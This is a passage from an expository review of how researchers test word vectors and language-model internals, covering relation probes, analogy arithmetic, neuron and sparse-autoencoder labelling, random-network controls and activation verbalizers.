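Grand and colleagues chose the words for the ends of each scale by intuition, along with some of the combinations of category and feature. They argue that this is no more help than any test of word vectors gets, because someone always has to pick the words to compare. No human ratings went into the scales, but someone had to know that animals differ in size and that "huge" and "tiny" belong at opposite ends. Nothing in the 300 numbers distinguishes the direction for size from the others. The nine lines for one feature did not agree closely, and each lay, on average, at 57 degrees to the average of the other eight. They did have something in common, though, since lines for different features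 were nearly at right angles.

A scale can also capture only some kinds of relation. It can rank a horse and a pony by size, but no obvious pair of opposites would capture the fact that riders put saddles on horses.

### Tests with labelled relations

Other tests begin with pairs of words that people have already sorted by relation. Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, introduced a collection called BLESS, which has 200 everyday nouns and several related words for each. The entry for "alligator" includes these:

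| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Member of the same category | lizard |
| Wider category | animal |
| Part | mouth |
| Attribute | aquatic |
| Event | swim |

Each noun also comes with random nouns, adjectives and verbs. Baroni and Lenci kept a random word only if every online worker who checked it thought it was unrelated to the noun. For each noun, they found the word of each type with the highest cosine similarity, then compared the scores across all 200 nouns.

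In a model that counted the two nearest content words on each side, members of the same category were closest. Events, wider categories and parts came next, then attributes, and finally the random words. With a window of 20 words, members of the same category were still closest, but events were clearly ahead of wider categories. This gives some support to the idea that long windows favour associated words, though Hill and colleagues found no evidence for it. In a model based on whole documents, like LSA, members of the same category still came first, but by a smaller margin.

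The cosine varies with the type of relation between two words, though only as a tendency over many words. Members of the same category usually score high, but a reader can't conclude from this that a particular neighbour belongs to the same category. The tendency also depends on what the program counts. When Baroni and Lenci included words like "the" and "of" in the counts, random nouns scored as high as words for parts and wider categories.

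*Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range* (Brown, Yee and colleagues) compares eight sets of vectors with 19 sets of human ratings. The vectors did best on overall similarity, but they also captured some relations between verbs and the people or things involved, such as "arrest" and "police", and between parts of an event, such as "election" and "candidate". CBOW and a related method, Skip-gram, were best at similarity, while GloVe was best at both kinds of relation. Psychologists can use this result to choose vectors for an experiment.

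The test by Brown and colleagues provides less evidence about whether vectors distinguish between relations. It uses cosine for every relation, so a model can score well on both the pair "arrest" and "police" and the pair "arrest" and "criminal". Those scores don't show who makes the arrest, which the researchers know because they sorted the pairs beforehand.

### How neighbour lists change with the text

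A model's vectors depend on which documents its training text happened to include, though all these tests treat the vectors as fixed. In 2018, Maria Antoniak and David Mimno studied how much this matters by training models on many resampled versions of a document collection and comparing words' neighbours across the models. They made each version by drawing documents at random, with replacement, until it had as many as the original. When the collection is large, each version leaves out about 37% of the original documents on average.

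These small changes strongly affected the distances between neighbours with every method they tried, and more so when the collection was small. They recommended averaging over many resampled collections and never relying on a single model.

The last six of the nine CBOW neighbours that Lake and Murphy printed for "dog" have cosines between 0.71 and 0.74, so a change of a few hundredths could put them in any order or bring in other words. That model learned from a vast amount of text. Vectors trained on a much smaller source, such as a historian's collection of letters, are presumably less stable. A historian who explained why one word ranked above another in such a collection might therefore be explaining a chance result, and a reader could probably explain the opposite order just as easily.

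### Analogies and the excluded answers

The most famous evidence that vectors contain relations is the arithmetic king − man + woman ≈ queen. If the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the one from "king" to "queen", then adding it to "king" should lead to "queen". An analyst gives one example of a relation and the program applies it to a new word, so no one has to choose a scale or train a classifier.

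Programs that solve these analogies usually refuse to return any of the three words in the question. In 2016, the linguist Tal Linzen showed that this rule makes the method look better than it is. The step is often so short that the result is still closest to the word it started from. Four more invented vectors show how that can happen:

- man: (1, 4, 1)
- woman: (1, 4, 2)
- king: (5, 2, 1)
- queen: (4, 2, 3)

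Here king − man + woman = (5, 2, 2). Its cosine with king is 0.985 and its cosine with queen is 0.970, so the answer is "king". Once the program excludes "king", the answer becomes "queen". But "queen" was already the nearest neighbour of "king", with a cosine of 0.915, so a program that ignored "man" and "woman" would have given the same answer.

The arithmetic raised the result's similarity to queen from 0.915 to 0.970. That improvement is evidence of a relation in the vectors, but counting correct answers doesn't measure it. Linzen addressed this by comparing the method with simpler ones, such as taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and attributed only the difference to the arithmetic.

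The rule that an answer can't repeat a word from the question matters most when people draw conclusions from a single answer. Researchers had used analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to…" to show that vectors contain prejudices about women. In 2020, Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the program couldn't have answered "doctor", because "doctor" was in the question. Without the rule, it often did. They objected that readers had attributed to the vectors an answer that the software had forced. They did not deny that vectors contain such biases, which other methods also find. The sum of "Vietnam" and "capital" that leads to "Hanoi" also deserves to be tested without the rule.

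### Reading relations inside a transformer

Neighbour lists and analogies use stored vectors, but a transformer changes these vectors to suit each sentence, and the changed vectors can contain much more. Lake and Murphy showed this with the vector for "bank" from the last layer of BERT. In "She swims toward the bank", its cosine was 0.74 with "shore" and 0.51 with "ATM". In "She deposits it at the bank", the figures were 0.51 and 0.66. They add that shifting a vector in the right direction is easier than representing in detail what a river bank is.

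Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for particular relations in these changed vectors. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add information about Miles Davis to the vector at his name. Later layers use that vector to produce "trumpet". Those later layers are complicated, but the researchers suspected that for a given relation they might behave almost like one simple formula:

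o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (Miles Davis) partway through the network, and o is the vector from which the model produces its next word. W is a table of numbers that stretches and turns s, b is a fixed shift, and β is a constant that corrects the size of the effect. For each relation, the researchers calculated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s changed o. They then applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same next word as the full model.

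The researchers tested 47 relations, from the instruments musicians play to the colours of fruit, mostly on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model for most subjects. The researchers also used the formula in reverse to find the change in s, the subject's vector, that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Applying that change to the vector for Miles Davis changed the model's answer. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses the information when it answers.

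A plain shift, as in the king and queen analogy, matched the model much less well than the full formula. The full formula also matched much less well when the researchers applied it to the subject's stored vector, before the early layers had added anything. A neighbour list made from stored vectors therefore misses much of the information a transformer has when it answers a question.

For other relations, such as that between companies and their chief executives, no formula of this kind reproduced GPT-J's answers. Hernandez and colleagues had kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so it held the knowledge in a form their method couldn't detect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a relation.

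A formula that works may not represent the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested each relation's formula on the subjects of all the other relations. Several formulas gave the right answer more than 70% of the time on a relation they were not made for. The formulas for a capital city's country and a food's country both seem to extract "country". The formula for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "smallest" starts the same way as "small".

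Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas mostly pick out broad properties, not distinct relations. That would explain why they could compress all 47 tables from about 788 million numbers to fewer than a million and get better results. Neighbour lists have a similar problem. "Tokyo" and "sushi" might both appear near "Japan", and a formula that produces "Japan" from both words does not show that one is the capital and the other a dish.

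Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the method works better for some relations than others. On OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, the formula for capital cities matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, and the one for people's fathers only 7.5%. The researchers could largely predict the success rates without using the relations. They gave the model each name followed by "is known for" and estimated which words it was ready to produce. The more readily the model's own answer for a relation came up there, correct or not, the more often the formula matched it, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

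On this account, the formula works well when the model's answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father 11% of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring, which checks only the first word or word fragment of an answer. When asked where each of 91 people had studied, their model gave an answer beginning with "University" for 54 of them. A formula that always produced "University" would have been scored as agreeing with the model in all 54 cases without identifying any of the universities.

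The results of such tests also depend on how researchers word the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using only the model's vector for that sentence. The classifier worked very well for grammatical tense in Llama 3.1 and less well in the smaller Gemma 2. Results also varied between layers, and changed in different ways when the researchers reworded the question, for example by offering "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

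Llama was poor at telling subjective statements from objective ones, but the classifier could recover many of its wrong answers from the middle layers. Valer and colleagues were therefore detecting the answer Llama would output, whether or not it was correct.

### Lake and Murphy's questions to BERT and GPT-2

Having a model complete a sentence is a more direct way to learn whether it can use a relation. Lake and Murphy gave BERT and GPT-2 sentences such as "A squirrel is a…" and "Squirrels are…" for 31 animals. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct category the highest probability among bird, insect, mammal and fish. For 19 of the animals, they also asked about parts, with legs, fins and wings as the options.

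| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, singular | 54.8% | 83.9% | 25% |
| Category, plural | 77.4% | 77.4% | 25% |
| Different categories for singular and plural | 51.6% | 35.5% | |
| Parts, singular | 0% | 47.3% | 33% |
| Parts, plural | 42.1% | 36.8% | 33% |

BERT classified "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird. When asked about the parts of an animal named in the singular, it chose wings every time. Changing a conjunction could also change its answer. After "Sharks are fish but dolphins are", it preferred "mammals", but with "and" in place of "but", it preferred "birds". Lake and Murphy concluded that BERT had some ideas about dolphins but was too dependent on exact wording to be credited with general knowledge.

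That seems fair for BERT, although the test may exaggerate its confusion. After "Dolphins are", BERT gave "mammals" a probability of 0.0024 and "fish" 0.0014. Both were far down its list, so the test compared two unlikely continuations. BERT had learned to predict what people write, and people seldom write sentences like "a squirrel is a mammal".

Lake and Murphy also tested phrases such as "empty stores", from Murphy's experiments on how people combine concepts. People know that empty stores lose money, although neither stores nor empty things typically do. They compared how likely GPT-2 rated "lose money" after "Empty stores", "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular stores" and "Empty things". It should have been most likely after "Empty stores", but GPT-2 rated it more likely after "Regular stores". GPT-2 also associated rust more strongly with new saws than with ancient ones, and stickiness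 more strongly with clean bowls than with dirty ones.

GPT-2 matched people on 7 of 15 phrases, while picking at random among five options would match about 3. Two of the 7 may have been easy because they repeated a word, as in "Russian novels are written in Russian". But the human score of 15 out of 15 was guaranteed, because Lake and Murphy used only the 15 of Murphy's 18 phrases on which people had given the expected answer.

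These results come from models several generations old, and some were soon out of date. In 2023, Jordan Coil and Vered Shwartz had GPT-3 explain pairs of nouns in its own words, such as "chocolate bunny" (chocolate in the shape of a bunny). It was almost perfect on familiar pairs. On new or rare ones, such as "chocolate crocodile", it made mistakes but did better than the people they tested. They suggested that its wide knowledge helped, and that working out new combinations takes people some effort. Its explanations often overlapped with text on the web, although copying helped less with the new pairs.

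### What current models can put into words

Current language models can state the relations that a neighbour list leaves out, such as the one between the Parthenon and statues, and can do so for less common words or a whole list of words. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which requires keeping track of exactly how one statement bears on another. Conclusions about what LSA or CBOW lacked therefore do not apply to these systems.

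Models have also improved at finding a link that nobody has named. In the *New York Times* game Connections, players sort 16 words into four groups of four by working out what the words in each group have in common. The puzzles are designed to mislead players, and several words usually fit more than one group. In 2024, Prisha Samadarshi and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18% of the puzzles. Models that reason at length before they answer have since done far better. Connections is a harder test of relations than naming a topic, because each puzzle has a correct answer that the player can't adjust to suit a first guess.

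A model that can state a relation may still be unable to use it. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described this pattern as "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a rhyme scheme or a cognitive bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When asked whether something was an example of a concept they had just defined, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had trouble producing and editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

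Mancoridis and colleagues were mainly criticising how people interpret tests. An exam needs only a few questions about each concept because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. A student who can define a concept can usually also recognise an example. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. This is a more exact version of the worry about interpretive charity, because readers who see a good definition will assume the model also has the abilities that normally come with it.

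One reply is that people have such gaps too. Many can define irony but still call an ordinary coincidence ironic. To show that the pattern is peculiar to models, researchers would have to test people on the same definitions and exercises, and compare how often each group fails the exercises after getting the definitions right. Another reply is that seven in ten is well above chance, which suggests that the models understand the concepts incompletely rather than only appearing to understand them.

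The age of the models also matters, because most of those in the study came out in 2024 or early 2025. In another test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was correct. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, but some of the models trained to reason at length rarely did.

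## Control experiments on descriptions of a network's inner workings

In most tests for relations in a model, researchers first choose what to look for, such as size, and then search the vectors for it. Researchers who study how networks work inside often start instead with one part of the network, collect examples of what it responds to, and try to work out what the examples have in common. This is like the "statue" puzzle, with a part of a network in place of the missing word.

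Unlike the "statue" puzzle, this procedure for describing part of a network has a natural control. Researchers can replace the part with random numbers, or the trained network with an untrained one, and see whether readers still find a meaning. Garfinkel used the same kind of control when he took his counsellor's answers from a table of random numbers.

### How a part of a network gets its name

The part of the network being described may be a neuron, which is a single number in one of the network's layers, or a direction that combines many neurons. Researchers call it a feature if they take it to stand for one thing. To name a feature, they usually run a lot of text through the network and keep the passages where the feature's value, called its activation, is highest. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a label. An example in a 2024 post by the research group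 EleutherAI highlights the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would label the feature "idioms".

Researchers can also look at which words a feature makes the network more likely to produce next. EleutherAI describes a feature whose top passages had assorted prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks highlighted, which suggested no label. But the words it promoted included "her", "she" and "herself", so its role was apparently to make female pronouns more likely.

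Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied lists of promoted words. The feed-forward layers of a transformer work by adding vectors to the vector for the current word:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each v is fixed once training ends, and each m depends on the text. Adding mv multiplies the weight of every possible next word w by exp(m × (w · v)), where w · v is the dot product of the two vectors. If m × (w · v) is 2, the word's weight is multiplied by about 7.4 before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Sorting the vocabulary by w · v therefore gives a list of the words that v promotes most. The list looks much like a nearest-neighbour list and, like one, it doesn't show how its words are related.

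Graduate students in language technology read the top 30 words for each of 160 vectors from a model trained on Wikipedia and 120 from GPT-2. They looked for any pattern that covered at least four words, and spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector. One GPT-2 list included drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi. The pattern is slightly less obvious in a list from the Wikipedia model that included policymakers, geneticists, ancestries and Ohioans.

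The students also read lists for random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones:

| Share of listed words that fitted a pattern | Real vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

The students found about two-fifths as many words in patterns in the random lists as in the real ones. That fraction overstates how much they imagined, because every pattern in the Wikipedia model's random lists consisted of names, which really were there and make up much of that model's vocabulary. The gap was much wider for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the words in GPT-2's real lists and 4% in its random ones. The students were therefore responding mostly to something in the network. Geva and colleagues think the students also missed patterns, since some, such as a list of European villages near rivers, would take specialist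 knowledge to see.

### One neuron with several meanings

Random directions did much better in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues first looked for neurons with a clear meaning in BERT's last layer. When they ran questions from the website Quora through the model, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", and a researcher who saw only these results might have called it a song neuron.

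The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia all began with a date. One was about plans for a football stadium and another about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In its top sentences from novels, Lara pulled a document out of a briefcase and Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't name this third pattern, but most readers will quickly come up with something like "taking things out".

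To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
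| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they can't have imagined most of the patterns they found in the top sentences. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that BERT used the neuron for anything in particular. The patterns also changed with the text, as they had for neuron 221. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

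Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so if one sentence lies far out along some direction, sentences much like it probably do too. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a given direction are about different things in each dataset. The patterns that annotators took for a neuron's meaning came mostly from the similarity of sentences that lie close together.

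The annotators also varied in how many patterns they found. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this difference partly to overactive imagination.

Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. Within a single dataset, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. The top ten sentences were a poor way to find these steadier trends, because a sentence touches on many things and the ones a reader notices may not be what the neuron tracks.

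The random controls in the two studies gave different results partly because they tested different things. Geva and colleagues asked how many of 30 single words fitted a pattern. The other study used ten whole sentences, which can share a topic, length, style or punctuation mark, so readers can find many more patterns in them.

### Sparse autoencoders and automatic scores

If a neuron has several meanings, researchers can try to split it up. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that networks have more things to represent than they have neurons, and so give each thing its own combination of neurons. To find those combinations, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector of activations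 x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately but penalises it for feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text.

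In one experiment, researchers had a colleague score features and neurons without knowing which was which, using passages that activated them strongly and others that activated them weakly. The median score was 12 for features, meaning the colleague had a confident and specific interpretation, and 0 for neurons, meaning the colleague had no idea what the neuron represented.

Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model. Labels need scores because they can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

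Fuzzing is one way to score a label. A language model is given the label and some passages with certain words marked. The marked words activated the feature in some passages but not in others, and the model has to pick out the passages where they did. A good score means that the label predicts where the feature is active.

### Labels for networks that had learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this whole procedure on networks that knew nothing about language. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared five versions of each:

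- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its parameters, matched to the average and spread of the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained model's stored word vectors left in place
- the model as it stood before training began
- the trained model with meaningless input, in which every occurrence of a word gets a fresh random vector

For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at various layers, using 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write the labels and do the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

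In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomized ones overlapped. Only the version with meaningless input scored near chance. Heap and colleagues found the same result when they repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much text and with autoencoders of different sizes. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and randomized networks.

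The scores separated trained from randomized networks better in small models. At 70 million parameters the randomized networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The larger models also had larger autoencoders with more features, so each feature could respond to something simple and easy to label. The gap may therefore have narrowed as much because of the autoencoders as because of the networks.

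The labels for the randomized networks often sound as if they describe something a network had learned:

| What activated the feature | Part of its label | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| "papers" | "written documents, such as academic papers, court documents, or printed materials" | abrasive papers; student essays; a vehicle's papers |
| "trainers" | "Nouns denoting people who train others" | tennis club staff; medical training devices; running shoes |
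| "Stark" | "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something" | Starkville, Mississippi; Stark Raving Solutions; Tony Stark |

The "trainers" and "Stark" labels are at least partly wrong, since the idea of training doesn't apply to running shoes and the idea of authority doesn't apply to Starkville. Each of these features responded to one word or part of a word. Llama added the rest of the meaning, much as the student in Garfinkel's experiment supplied what the counsellor must have meant.

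Labels for the trained network weren't always better. One of its features was active on code fragments such as "path", "expand" and "user", but its label was about punctuation and clause boundaries.

### Why an accurate label can reveal nothing learned

The "papers" label is more instructive because it is largely accurate. The word usually refers to documents, and anyone with the label could predict where the feature would be active. But the label isn't evidence of learning, since the network had learned nothing.

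An untrained network assigns each token a random vector and uses the same vector every time the token occurs. The later layers change this vector by fixed random rules, so "papers" still produces similar activations wherever it appears. The autoencoder is trained, so it can learn a dedicated feature for that pattern. A language model then reads the passages, finds "papers" in all of them and writes a label based on what it has learned about papers. In the fuzzing test, the correctly marked passages are the ones with "papers" marked, so the label gets a high score. In the version with meaningless input, "papers" no longer has a consistent vector, so the scores drop to chance.

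Heap and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why random layers might preserve structure. Suppose the input x is a combination of a few active items from a long list z, so that x = Dz, where D is a table of numbers that gives each item its direction. If a random layer multiplies x by another table W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few items are still active in z, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder that could find the items in x may therefore also find them in Wx. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations the outputs of random networks still looked like combinations of a few items, sometimes more so than the inputs did. The researchers leave open whether this explains the results for language models.

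A different measure did tell the trained and randomized networks apart. For each feature, the researchers worked out how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy H is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later features depended less on single words. In randomized networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

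A feature is useful evidence when it responds to many different tokens, giving it high entropy, and has a label that predicts them. High entropy alone isn't enough, since the version with meaningless input had the highest entropy, and its features responded to many different tokens for no reason anyone could describe. In the randomized networks, labels became less accurate as entropy rose. The trained network had some features with both high entropy and accurate labels, which are much harder to explain as the labeller's own contribution.

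Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks. They don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing real. They mention earlier work on models that play chess, in which autoencoders recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones. Chess may differ from language because useful ideas about the game, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single symbols the way many ideas in language correspond to words.

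Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control two years earlier by shuffling the numbers inside their trained network. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", while the others responded to odd subsets of things like computer code, which the researchers could make little sense of. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would. The two studies agree fairly well on what random networks contain, but Bricken and colleagues judged the features by looking at them, while Heap and colleagues showed that the usual automatic score would often fail to separate features of random networks from those of trained ones.

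### When the reader is another language model

In fuzzing, the labelling model works from passages of text that anyone can check. Newer methods instead feed one model's activations directly into another, which answers questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call the first model the target and the second the verbalizer, and test two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts the target's vector for one token into the verbalizer's prompt. LIT, or latent interpretation tuning, first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about such vectors, then inserts the vectors for all the tokens.

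Privileged information here means information that someone can get only by looking inside the target network. The answers of a verbalizer, a model that describes the target's inner workings in words, are useful if they contain some of this information. But a verbalizer also has broad knowledge of the world, so its answers may come from that knowledge instead, just as readers of neighbour lists may interpret them using what they already know.

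Earlier studies had tested verbalizers with questions such as which currency a country uses. The target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to get "dollar" from the target's activations. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which the same model got the original text and the question, with no activations at all. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

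| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the model that had only the text. Patchscopes did badly even though the scoring favoured it. It produced an answer for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

A verbalizer may be able to recover the input text from the target's activations, even though it doesn't see the text. Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the input from those activations, then had an ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the rebuilt text. With text rebuilt from all the activations in one layer, Llama 3 again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the input for a well-informed reader to answer the questions, so answering them correctly can't show that the verbalizer read anything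 else.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people, giving each a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies. In the first version, the details fitted the stereotypes that go with the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. In the third, both the people and the details were made up, down to the names of the countries. The results for country of origin were typical of the drop from version to version:

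| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled details | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up details | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 probably came from the verbalizer's own learned associations between names and countries, which can produce good answers as long as the stereotypes hold. When the target had learned shuffled details, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the target had learned.

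The zeros for made-up details are weaker evidence than they seem, because the verbalizer could score only by spelling out words it had never seen, which would be hard for any reader. When the researchers also trained the verbalizer on the made-up world, its accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.33 with LIT. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations did about as well, so the details may also have been hard to extract from those activations by any method.

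In the reverse test, which is more damaging, the verbalizer had learned about the made-up world and the target hadn't, so a verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But even those must have come from the verbalizer, since the target had never learned them.

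These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Li and colleagues still think verbalizers are promising. They suggest a fairer test, using questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer changed its answer when given the target's activations, that would suggest it was reading them.

### Scoring features without labels

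If labels bring in the labeller's knowledge, one solution is to do without them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the word intrusion task from research on topic models. A reader sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out, without anyone having to put the feature's meaning into words.

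The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Guessing would have found it 20% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83. It usually did a little worse than the researchers, which suggests it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

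In another version of the experiment, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If each feature meant one thing that was either present or absent, a reader could only guess which passage was different. Llama 3.1 picked out a weak passage from among the strongest ones 51% of the time. Passages that activate a feature strongly therefore often differ from those that activate it weakly, and a label based on the top passages may not cover the rest.

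This method removes the labeller's wording, but it doesn't show whether untrained networks would also do well, and Paulo and Belrose tested none. The intruder should be very easy to spot for a feature that responds only to "papers", because that word would be marked in four of the passages and some other word in the fifth. Their results also give some reason to expect untrained networks to do well. Across the 105 features, human scores on the intruder task correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, and randomized networks passed the fuzzing test. Running the intruder task on one of Heap and colleagues' randomized networks would show whether it does well there too.

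### Changing the network to test a label

A stronger test of a label is to change the feature and see whether the network's output changes as the label predicts. Hernandez and colleagues did this for relations by editing the vector for Miles Davis, which changed GPT-J's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". An untrained network can't pass such a test, because its output is gibberish with or without the change.

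Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on activations from the middle of the network, with no information about how later parts used them. So if a feature's effects on the output also make sense, the autoencoder can't be the reason. The DNA feature, for example, made strings such as "AGT" and "GCC" more likely. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched the feature's label. They also had Claude use the labels to predict which words a feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

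Geva and colleagues tested their reading of word lists in a similar way. They spent less than five minutes searching the lists for vectors that promoted words like "safe" and "thank", then amplified ten of them while GPT-2 continued prompts chosen to bring out abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, with a small loss in fluency. When they used an automatic toxicity rating to pick the ten vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. The readers had evidently noticed something that affected GPT-2's output, but the test shows only that the vectors made its text milder, not that each one stood for a single idea.

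Interventions can mislead too. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a direction inside a network may produce the expected output by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use, leading the researcher to credit the direction with a role it never had. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions. They attribute the illusions that Makelov's team found in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its method, but credit the examples with moving the field forward. Both sides accept that the output changed but disagree about what this shows about how the network works without intervention.

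### The case for readable neurons

The case for sparse autoencoders assumes that single neurons are hard to interpret, and not every researcher accepts this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. They used neurons to trace circuits, the chains of parts that cause a model to produce a particular output. They therefore tested mainly whether a few neurons cause an output, and a person might still struggle to say what each of those neurons means.

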